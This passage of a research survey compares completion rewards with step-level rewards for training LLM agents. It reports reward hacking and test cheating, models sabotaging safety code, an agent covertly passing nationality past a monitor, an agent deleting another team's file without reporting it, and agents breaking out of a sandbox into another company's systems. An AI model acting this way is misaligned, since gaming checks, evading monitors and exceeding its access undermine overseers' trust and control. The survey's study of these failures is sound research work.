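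The reward formula helps explain why such a poor scorer did not ruin training. A turn in a successful attempt receives a reward between 0 and 2, and a turn in a failed attempt receives one between −2 and 0. Whatever the scorer's output, no turn in a failed attempt can receive more than a turn in a successful one. The method also compares turns at the same position in different attempts instead of adding up their scores, so extra turns don't accumulate reward. In AgentPRM, by contrast, the score alone determined which reply training favoured. The formula's protection disappears when every attempt in a group fails, because all differences in reward then come from the scorer.

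The Qwen team used a similar safeguard when training a model to predict how an environment will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how such a model can raise its score from a language-model judge by inserting praise for itself into its predictions. Praise cannot influence a fixed program that checks whether a prediction is correct, so the team based part of the reward on such a program.

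The accuracy of a denser reward matters, as do safeguards against exploiting it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2% on a single mathematics problem with a carefully built step-by-step reward, and 10.2% with a reward for the answer alone.

Recent surveys differ on whether sparse or dense rewards lead to more hacking. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the hacking by agents to sparse supervision, which leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. For example, an agent can call a search tool, ignore the results and guess the answer. Wang and colleagues recommend rewarding individual tool calls.

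*OpenReward* (2025) supports part of each view. It trained an agent to judge long answers with the help of search tools. The agent searched too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgement, and too much when it received an unconditional bonus for using the tools. Giving the bonus only when the final judgement was correct improved the agent's behaviour, although the paper does not claim that this eliminates reward hacking. Under this condition, an agent gains nothing from searching if its judgement is wrong. But if each search increased the bonus, an agent that usually judged correctly could still gain from unnecessary searches.

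## Where the completion check differs from what people want

The case for completion rewards assumes that completing the task is what people want from the agent. This assumption fails if the completion check accepts an attempt in which the agent did not do the task, or if the agent does the task but causes harm or waste along the way. ALFWorld's check almost rules out the first problem but does not address the second.

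### What the ALFWorld check covers

An ALFWorld agent can influence the completion check only by playing the game. The check reads the simulator's stored facts, and Shridhar and colleagues let those facts change only through the rules for the listed commands. The simulator records an apple as hot only after a valid heating command, whatever the agent writes in its thoughts.

The completion check differs from what people want because the instructions leave out things people care about. Shridhar and colleagues generate the instructions from templates that name an object, a place and sometimes a condition such as "hot" or "clean". In the eight-turn attempt at the apple task, the agent opened the fridge on its second turn and never closed it. Most people would want it closed, but the instruction doesn't mention it, so the attempt still earned a reward of 1. An agent would earn the same reward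 if it left every cabinet open or heated three potatoes before it found the apple.

Designers could add a condition that the fridge must be closed, because the simulator records whether it is. They could not add one for broken plates or fires, which the simulator does not model. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the general problem compression, meaning that an evaluator gives the same score to many behaviours that people would rank differently. A completion reward has only two scores, so training on it does not favour a tidy success over a careless one.

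### Success and safe success

Researchers have measured what a completion check leaves out, using simulators where an agent can do damage. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks. The agents saw images of the room and chose commands such as "open" and "place inside". A program recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it also met every safety condition its actions triggered.

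Some of these conditions depend on order. If a plate is stained, the agent should wipe it before putting an apple on it. An agent that puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards leaves the same final state, so a check of that state alone gives both orders the same result.

Two benchmarks extend this work. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests hazards that arise from the positions of objects, for example when an agent moves a support while something is standing on it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a simulated robot arm directly. It keeps the tasks of two existing benchmarks and adds limits on contact force, how far the robot may push other objects, and how far it may tilt what it carries.

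| Benchmark | Agent | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) | Share of successes that were unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IS-Bench* | GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 58 |
| *IS-Bench* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 46 |
| *SafeRelBench* | GPT-5.4 | 73 | 40 | 45 |
| *SafeRelBench* | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65 | 33 | 49 |
| *SafeVLA-Bench*, tabletop | VLA-Adapter | 97.6 | 80.6 | 17 |
| *SafeVLA-Bench*, kitchen | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9 | 44.2 | 46 |

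In the household and kitchen tests, about half of the successes were unsafe. Some of the violations are minor. For example, Fan and colleagues count a violation if the robot moves a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres. In one task, which involved taking an object out of a drawer, every success by every model broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule more than with the models.

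The gap also depends on the kind of hazard. In *SafeRelBench*'s control tasks, which have no position-related hazards, Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded 94% of the time and succeeded safely 91% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 93% and 65%, so it often broke safety rules even in these tasks.

These results show that success is an incomplete measure, but not that training on success makes agents less safe. The first two benchmarks tested prompted general models. *SafeVLA-Bench* includes two models trained by reinforcement learning, and each succeeded unsafely in 20% of its tabletop attempts. Thirteen models trained by imitation, with similar success rates, did so in 17% to 24% of theirs. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning did no extra harm.

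More capable robots are not reliably safer, even though robots in the tabletop and kitchen tests broke a rule less often in successful attempts (22%) than in failed ones (58%). Among five kitchen models that Fan and colleagues tested under the same conditions, success rose from 43% to 82% while the share of safe attempts stayed at about half. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also found that models with higher success rates were not necessarily safer.

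Much of the gap in *IS-Bench* comes from safety conditions that were left unstated. The table shows results for agents prompted only to consider potential hazards. When GPT-4o was instructed to identify the risks first and then plan around them, its success rate fell to 53.8% and its safe success rate did not change. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, safe success doubled to 67.5%, with a success rate of 76.3%. The model could meet most of the conditions when they were listed, but often failed to work out for itself which ones applied.

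Training can also reduce unsafe behavior if the designers can check safety. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts from a robot model that already succeeded 99.5% of the time on a set of tabletop tasks. They made 607 pairs from these attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting state, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell slightly, to 98.7%. A completion reward could not have produced this improvement from the same pairs, because both attempts in each pair would have earned a reward of 1.

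### Coding agents and their tests

The check is weaker when the agent works on a computer. A coding agent usually counts as successful if its program passes a set of tests, each of which compares the program's output for a chosen input with the expected output. The agent can pass without solving the problem, because the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs and the agent may be able to access the files that determine its score. NIST, the US standards agency, describes another weakness called solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test task using information it would not have in the realistic setting.

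METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on another. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the first set because it could see the whole scoring program. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured cheating more directly by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass the tests, which made any pass proof of cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

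Training an agent against a faulty completion check can also make it misbehave outside the training task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways of cheating, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

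Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *ImpossibleBench* found in 2025 that stronger models cheated more, but that pattern no longer holds across developers, because one of the strongest available models now cheats least.

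Gray Swan's test includes harm to others as well as tampering with the score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success, just as ALFWorld's check accepts an open fridge.

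Agents may cheat more than tests detect. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the cheating rates from the institute's tests as lower bounds, because the language model that checks for cheating can miss some of it. Agents may also look for answers outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

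What agents know about the acceptance rule also affects whether they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Unlike a label in a shared record, a rejection during training lowers the reward and so makes the behaviour less likely.

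### The argument for judging steps

Some safety researchers reach the opposite conclusion to Fei and colleagues. They argue that rewarding final outcomes lets an agent learn any sequence of actions that leads to a high reward, including sequences that no human foresaw or would recognise as harmful. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call such behaviour multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are each necessary for the reward. Designers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward, which works only if they can recognise the hacking.

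MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ that maximises the immediate reward plus all the later rewards it leads to:

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big]$$

MONA removes the sum and adds an approval reward, $r^A$, to the immediate reward, $r^I$:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

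The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action.

In the apple task, a completion reward reinforces all eight turns equally. Under MONA, the overseer would approve "go to fridge 1" because the fridge is a sensible place to look, and later success would not increase that approval. The approval is a form of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it changes the best policy by design if that policy relies on a plan the overseer would not approve.

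### The three MONA experiments

In the first experiment, the agent helped write the completion check. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote tests for it and then wrote a program. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the agent's tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the agent received less reward but wrote better programs, although both agents received the same ratings. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, because the later reward did not count towards the first step, in which the agent wrote them.

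In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality and almost never triggered the monitor, so it had learned to pass on the nationality covertly. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and its score did not change when the nationality did.

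The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. MONA's advantage therefore came from ignoring later rewards rather than from the quality of the approval.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the attempt ended when it detected a block falling in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two blocks, earning the reward twice. MONA prevented this, but a completion reward would also have prevented it, because an agent can earn that reward only once. Unlike the other two experiments, which are evidence against outcome rewards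 more generally, this one is evidence against repeatable rewards.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will normally earn less reward than one trained to maximise the total. In the coding experiment, the lost reward came from cheating, so the programs improved. But when the outcome reward is accurate, earning less of it means doing worse work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it, because an overseer would not have approved it in advance.

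The same drawback could arise in ALFWorld. An overseer who expected CDs to be in drawers would approve of searching there first, and the agent would learn a slower search than Fei and colleagues' agent, which learned to try the dining table.

Approval also has to be independent of results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking its decision. The agent then learned to send nationality to the fixed copy, and the reward hacking returned. This matters for process reward models, whose scores people often treat as judgements of steps. Choudhury's scorer learned from the results of past attempts, so if the completion check wrongly accepted a final state, the scorer would learn to favour steps towards it. The scorer would then have the check's weaknesses as well as its own errors.

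MONA also does not prevent an agent from gaining reward with a single bad action. In its second step, the coding agent could still write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For current systems, they suggest better monitoring instead of MONA, because they consider the systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify using it. They wrote this in January 2025, before agents broke into another company's systems to find test answers, so their judgement about the stakes is worth reconsidering.

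### Which judge is harder to fool

Fei and colleagues remove human judgement from the middle of an attempt because an agent can exploit it, whereas Farquhar and colleagues include it there because an agent can exploit the completion check at the end.

| | Completion reward | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an action more likely | The attempt succeeded | An overseer expected the action to help |
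| Methods that nobody foresaw | The agent can learn them, good or bad | The agent learns them only if the overseer sees their value |
| How the agent can exploit it | Reach a final state that the check wrongly accepts | Choose an action that looks better than it is |

The better choice depends on whether the final check or the judge of steps is harder to exploit. In ALFWorld, it is the final check, because an agent cannot change the stored facts without doing what the commands describe. Choudhury's agent, by contrast, raised its step scores while completing fewer tasks. Judges of steps can also be wrong, as the one in *RLAnything* often was. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding task, the judge of steps was harder to exploit because the agent wrote the final check itself, even though the judge did not account for how well the tests covered the problem.

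Most real tasks fall between these two. A robot's camera can show whether the apple is in the fridge, but not whether the robot cracked a shelf on the way. When an agent repairs a program, the final check is fairly strong if the tests are thorough and the agent cannot see or alter them, but weaker if there are only a few tests and the agent can see them. The hackability theorem applies to both kinds of reward unless they rank all policies as people would, so it does not show which kind to use.

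Designers can also judge the steps but give the reward only at the end. *IS-Bench* and *SafeRelBench* use fixed programs to inspect the whole attempt, including the order of actions. A reward of 1 for completing the task without breaking any safety condition, and 0 otherwise, would give the agent no intermediate credit to collect and would not depend on a learned scorer. If all five attempts at a task succeeded but only two were safe, this reward would favour the safe ones, whereas a reward for completion alone would score all five the same.

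The drawback is that people have to write the conditions. Lu and colleagues had language models propose them and people check them, task by task, and the conditions cover only the risks that someone thought of. Writing them also brings back the human assumptions that Fei and colleagues wanted to leave out of the reward. Leaving those assumptions out does little harm in a text game where nothing breaks, but it can cause damage in a real kitchen.

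A stricter check also makes rewards rarer. If each model had the same chance of earning a reward on every task in *IS-Bench*, GPT-4o would earn no reward in about one in 4,400 groups of five attempts when success is rewarded, and in about one in eight when only safe success is rewarded. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which succeeded in 9.8% of tasks and succeeded safely in 6.8%, the share of groups with no reward would rise from 60% to 70%.

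## Learning from a reward that arrives only at the end

Under a completion reward, an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Fei and colleagues' model initially succeeded 31% of the time in ALFWorld. Initial success rates are far lower for other models and tasks. Once the agent succeeds nearly every time, groups it can learn from become rare again.

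### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and all succeed with probability $p^n$. Neither result gives a signal, so

$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^n + p^n.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | No signal, groups of 5 (%) | No signal, groups of 8 (%) | Groups of 5 needed per useful group |
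|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 | 92 | 20.4 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 66 | 4.4 |
| 0.30 | 17 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.97 | 86 | 78 | 7.1 |

Larger groups help less than these figures suggest, because they use more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, 640 attempts yield about six useful groups whether they are split into groups of five or eight. When success is this rare, almost every success is the only one in its group, so there are about as many useful groups as successes.

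When tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average success rate gives a lower limit on the share of groups that give no signal. The expression is convex in $p$, so spreading success rates around the same average can only raise that share. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets no signal from 6% of groups of five, while an agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half gets no signal from any group. If Fei and colleagues' agent succeeded in 97% of its attempts near the end of training, at most about 18 of the 128 groups in each step still gave a signal.

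Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, measured this in ALFWorld with the same untrained model that Fei and colleagues started from. The model made a group of eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. All eight failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14, so 39% of the groups gave no signal. No single success rate could explain both figures, since a rate of 16% would make a quarter of the groups fail completely but would almost never produce eight successes in a row. During 60 rounds of training, the share of groups without a signal averaged about 40%.

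In other experiments, the shortage is worse at either the start or the end of training. In a sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every attempt failed in about 90% of groups at the start. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on mathematics, reports that the number of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training.

Useless groups take as long to produce as useful ones, and making attempts took about 95% of the training time in Zhai and Wang's setup. Useless groups also weaken the update when the method averages over all attempts in a batch. If 40% of the attempts have an advantage of zero, the average is 40% smaller than it would be without them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative test performance. The correlation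 does not establish the cause, since a weaker model naturally fails every attempt on more problems.

### Replacing groups that teach nothing

DAPO's remedy is to keep sampling. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the program discards any group in which all are right or all are wrong, then draws new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five changes that together raised the score from 30%, so the eight-point gain is what it added on top of the other four. One of those four was a penalty for overlong answers, so the model did not learn from correctness alone.

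The extra sampling can take a lot of computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that filling a batch took up to three to nine times as many samples, and its developers saved surplus mixed groups for the next batch. This matters more for household agents, because one sample can mean 30 turns of play instead of one written answer. Zhai and Wang therefore stop a group after ten turns if its attempts have taken nearly identical actions. Training finished 10.7% faster, and success on 50 held-out tasks was 2.5 points higher, a difference of about one task. In an earlier test on 100 groups, this rule would have stopped 21, including four mixed groups that would have been useful.

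Resampling does not solve the problem of tasks that the agent almost never completes. At a success rate of 1%, the program discards 95% of the groups of five, so the agent mostly practises tasks of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of DAPO and gives harder problems more attempts instead. The number of attempts needed rises quickly with difficulty, and an agent with a 1% success rate needs 69 for an even chance of at least one success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems, which helps only after a success has occurred. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys other remedies. Some methods predict which problems will be uninformative and skip them, and one calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, even when all rewards are equal.

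### Completion rewards against richer ones

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often the same model received rewards during training, a comparison that Fei and colleagues did not make. In TextWorld, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 games and tested it on 100 others. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which relies on a second model's predictions, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task.

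| Reward during training | Games won with PPO (%) | Games won with RLOO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 29 | 29 |
| Completion only | 41 | 35 |
| One reward every 2.89 steps | 29 | 55 |
| One reward every 1.17 steps | 58 | 55 |

The densest reward beat the completion reward under both methods, by 17 and 20 points. The intermediate density helped RLOO but left PPO no better than the untrained model. With 100 test games, chance could easily produce a ten-point difference between two agents, so PPO's drop from 41% to 29% may not be real. The two larger gains are harder to explain by chance in the test games, although another training run might have given different results. Wang and Ammanabrolu report games won but not the reward collected, so we can't tell whether the 29% agent had learned to collect progress rewards without finishing.

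An eight-billion-parameter model was also trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks such as fixing a bug in a Python library. Before this training, the model scored 4%.

| Reward in SWE-Gym | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 4.2 |
| Share of tests passed | 22 |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a model built for judging code | 7.2 |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3 |

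Wang and Ammanabrolu reward the agent once, at the end of an attempt, with the share of tests it passed. They call this a dense reward and conclude that dense rewards are essential for complex reasoning, but it is a graded outcome reward. It provides a signal even when no attempt succeeds. Suppose four attempts pass 20%, 20%, 60% and 20% of the tests. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four an advantage of zero, while the share of tests passed gives the third an advantage of +1.73. The experiment therefore supports partial credit at the end of an attempt, but is not evidence for rewarding individual turns.

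The measure of success is also unclear. The test set contains 25 tasks, so one attempt at each would give a success rate that is a multiple of 4%, but none of the four scores for trained agents is a multiple of 4%. Wang and Ammanabrolu call the scores success rates in one place, but elsewhere say they report the share of tests passed in SWE-Gym. If the scores are shares of tests passed, the best agent was trained on the same quantity that the evaluation measured. It may then have learned to pass more tests without completing many more tasks, which is the risk that advocates of completion rewards warn about.

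### A low starting rate can be enough

Some of Wang and Ammanabrolu's other results favour completion rewards. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO raised its success rate from 1% to 59% in TextWorld games with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest, and from 3% to 51% in games with eight rooms, twelve objects and a four-step quest.

The other methods did much worse from the same starting point. On the eight-step games, the small model reached only 2% success with group-normalised advantages and stayed at zero with RLOO. The arithmetic does not support blaming this on groups without signal. On the easiest games the model started at 15%, so with groups of four, the size Wang and Ammanabrolu list for group-normalised training, nearly half the groups should have contained both successes and failures. Yet this method raised the success rate by only three points, to 18%, while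 PPO reached 88%. PPO's predictions let it assign different credit to different parts of an attempt, which may explain the gap. Wang and Ammanabrolu also tuned their training settings with PPO on these same easy games, so the comparison probably favours PPO.

Agents also need enough turns to reach a first success. On the easiest games, which take four steps to win, PPO reached 55% with a limit of six steps and 88% with a limit of sixteen. In SWE-Gym, training achieved nothing when the agent could make only 10 tool calls, but raised the score from 4% to 22% when it could make 40.

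### Demonstrations and easier tasks first

A warm start means training the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. TextWorld generates a winning solution with each game, so Wang and Ammanabrolu could use these solutions as demonstrations. They divided a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, assuming that one demonstration costs as much as ten games of reinforcement learning.

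| Demonstrations | Games of reinforcement learning | Won, same kind of game (%) | Won, eight-step games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54 | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 62 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 72 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 85 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 55 |

On the kind of game used in training, an agent trained on 60 demonstrations and then 400 games did almost as well as one trained on 5,000 games without demonstrations, which scored 88%. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend this mixture and argue that reinforcement learning is essential for harder games. Their results support the mixture better than they support the claim about harder games. Of the 100 harder games, the agent trained on demonstrations alone won 55 and the agent trained on the mixture won 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 40 demonstrations, adding reinforcement learning slightly lowered the scores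 on both kinds of game.

Demonstrations have to suit the environment. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on ALFWorld demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning in TextWorld, or the reverse, its performance quickly collapsed. They suggest that habits learned in one environment conflicted with the commands of the other.

Easier tasks can also supply the first successes. After training on two-room games with a four-step quest, the small model won 12% of the eight-step games instead of 1%. Training on eight-room games raised this to 21%. With groups of five, these rates would lower the share of groups without signal from 95% to 53% and 31%. These results support a curriculum, in which the agent moves to harder tasks as it improves. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend one, though these experiments measured how well skills carried over to the harder games and did not continue training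 on them.

Training on more types of task also helped. In ALFWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 tasks of a single type completed 59% of tasks across all types, while one trained on 1,000 tasks from four types completed 80%. The second agent also did better on the single type the first was trained on, completing 82% of those tasks compared with 63%.

### Why one ALFWorld agent needed demonstrations

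Wang and Ammanabrolu's untrained model completed no ALFWorld tasks, so they gave it 300 demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The gains they report imply that the demonstrations raised its success rate to about 47%. Fei and colleagues used no demonstrations.

The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Fei and colleagues' prompt gives the syntax for each kind of action, while Wang and Ammanabrolu's asks the model to end its output with an action that begins with a verb, and gives "open box" as the example. Neither prompt lists the commands valid at the current turn. An agent that has to guess the form of a command might try "turn on microwave", which ALFWorld rejects, and never find "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". The environment's reply, "Nothing happens", doesn't show whether the wording or the plan was wrong.

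The same bare prompt works better in TextWorld because the game's instructions nearly spell out the solution. One game's instructions are to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take a calendar from it. Each step closely resembles the command that performs it. In ALFWorld, an agent instructed to heat an apple and put it in the fridge has to work out the steps, find the apple and guess the commands.

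The choice of model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded at least once in 75 of Zhai and Wang's 100 groups. In Deshpande's *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, completed only 1.7% of ALFWorld tasks before training. Wang and Ammanabrolu used models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and do not state which one produced their ALFWorld results, so model size may also have contributed to those results. Running the same model with Fei and colleagues' prompt would separate the two explanations.

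### When training collapses

Early gains in training do not always last. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses slippery ice, and WebShop. In the gambling task and Sokoban, the agents' performance improved and then collapsed. Their varied reasoning gave way to a few fixed phrases, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap". The WebShop agents, which started with high rewards, did not collapse.

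The spread of rewards within groups often narrowed before performance fell. With PPO in Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the agent was performing near its best, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. Large spikes in the size of the updates followed, after which the agent rarely recovered. Training only on tasks with widely varying rewards delayed or prevented the collapse. In Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of tasks whose rewards varied most extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% avoided the collapse. The benefit was smaller with group-normalised advantages.

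*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. When the attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the update. The drift penalty and the bonus for varied output stay as strong as before, so they dominate. The researchers sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied and measured both contributions. The task's contribution grew with the variation, while that of the penalty and bonus stayed flat. They also trained four agents, each on a different quarter of the sorted tasks, and performance declined steadily from the agent trained on the most varied rewards to the one trained on the least varied.

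The filter keeps the tasks in each batch whose rewards vary most. It raised the average score for every method and model tested, but not every individual result. With PPO, a three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. With group-normalised advantages, the Frozen Lake score fell by three points. The filter also stopped helping when the ice was so slippery that luck caused most of the variation in reward.

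Collapse is not specific to completion rewards, since *RAGEN-2* lists Sokoban's reward as dense and Frozen Lake's as two-valued. Discarding uninformative groups is not always best. *Target Policy Optimization* found that revisiting them can help by keeping the agent near the policy that made the latest attempts. A drift penalty instead pulls the agent back towards the model it started from, and this difference may explain why the two papers disagree.

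### When the first success does not come

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a model answering questions got a reward of 1 only if its answer matched the reference exactly. Over several hundred training steps, it earned nothing for its answers, and its total reward never exceeded the 0.2 available for correct formatting. The researchers then rewarded word overlap between the answer and the reference, and the average task reward was 0.23 by step 5. This graded outcome reward gave the model something to learn from, but it also rewarded wrong answers that shared words with the right one.

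*S-GRPO* (2026) describes the same deadlock in models that answer questions about specialised images. It mixes supervised examples into reinforcement learning so that the model does not have to find the first correct answer by itself.

Deshpande reports a similar difficulty in ALFWorld with small models, including one with 1.2 billion parameters. They tended to explore the room without pursuing the task and gave up after about 50 steps. Deshpande attributes the aimless exploration to their instruction tuning and writes that extra rewards were necessary to make them act. Completing the task earned 1. Taking an object and putting it somewhere earned 0.25, or 0.35 if the agent also heated, cooled or cleaned it. An agent that took at least ten actions without picking up or moving anything lost 0.05, and repetitive behaviour also reduced the reward.

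The smallest model's success rate rose from 5.7% before any training to 53.6% after demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The main comparison includes demonstrations alone but not demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on completion alone, so it does not test whether the extra rewards were necessary. The extra rewards also conflict with completion, because an agent that reliably heats an object but puts it in the wrong place earns more on average than one that completes 30% of its tasks and earns nothing on the rest.

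Even with partial credit, some groups provided no signal because their rewards were all equal. Deshpande used language models to simulate the environments during training, and 35% to 47% of groups across three environments had equal rewards, depending on the simulator. The simulator with fewer such groups produced better agents in all nine comparisons, but it also referred to nonexistent objects less often.

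### When completion alone is enough

An agent does not need to succeed at every task early in training if what it learns from one task helps with others. Fei and colleagues' ALFWorld run made about 64,000 attempts. If it sampled tasks evenly, about 8,300 of them were heating tasks. At a success rate of 1%, the agent would succeed at about 80 of these, and each success would be an example of how to use the microwave. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would probably succeed once or not at all. Learning therefore depends on the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts at related tasks, and making many attempts can compensate for a low rate only to a point.

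The agent's successes also have to depend on its actions, as they do in ALFWorld, where the same commands always have the same result. In a more random environment, a completion reward would often reinforce bad actions that happened to precede a success, and the agent would need many more attempts to average this out. As the agent improves, it needs new tasks that it sometimes fails, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, and nearly all its attempts would otherwise fall into such groups.

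Where these conditions fail, designers can help the agent reach its first successes before they change the reward. They can list the commands in the prompt, provide a few hundred demonstrations or start with easier tasks. These aids bring in some of the human guidance that Fei and colleagues wanted to avoid, but unlike partial credit for unfinished tasks, they do not give the agent a new reward to exploit. The case for partial credit is strongest when the agent still never succeeds with this help, or when demonstrations and easier tasks are unavailable.

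## Finer feedback that keeps completion as the goal

Suppose an agent takes the apple from the table, puts it in the fridge without heating it and writes "done". The attempt gets a reward of 0. If two of the other four attempts at the task succeeded, every turn in the failed one has an advantage of −0.82. Training then makes the correct step, "take apple 1 from diningtable 1", less likely, as well as the later mistake. Averaging over many groups corrects such errors of credit assignment, but it requires more attempts.

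A reward for taking the apple would help, but the agent could then pursue that reward instead of completing the task. Researchers have therefore looked for finer feedback that keeps completion as the goal. Some derive credit for individual turns from the completion reward. Others add dense signals but limit their influence, which AgentPRM does not do.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

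Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, because agents go in circles, try commands that do nothing and return to places they have already searched. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repetitions to compare actions. Their method, GiGPO, has four steps:

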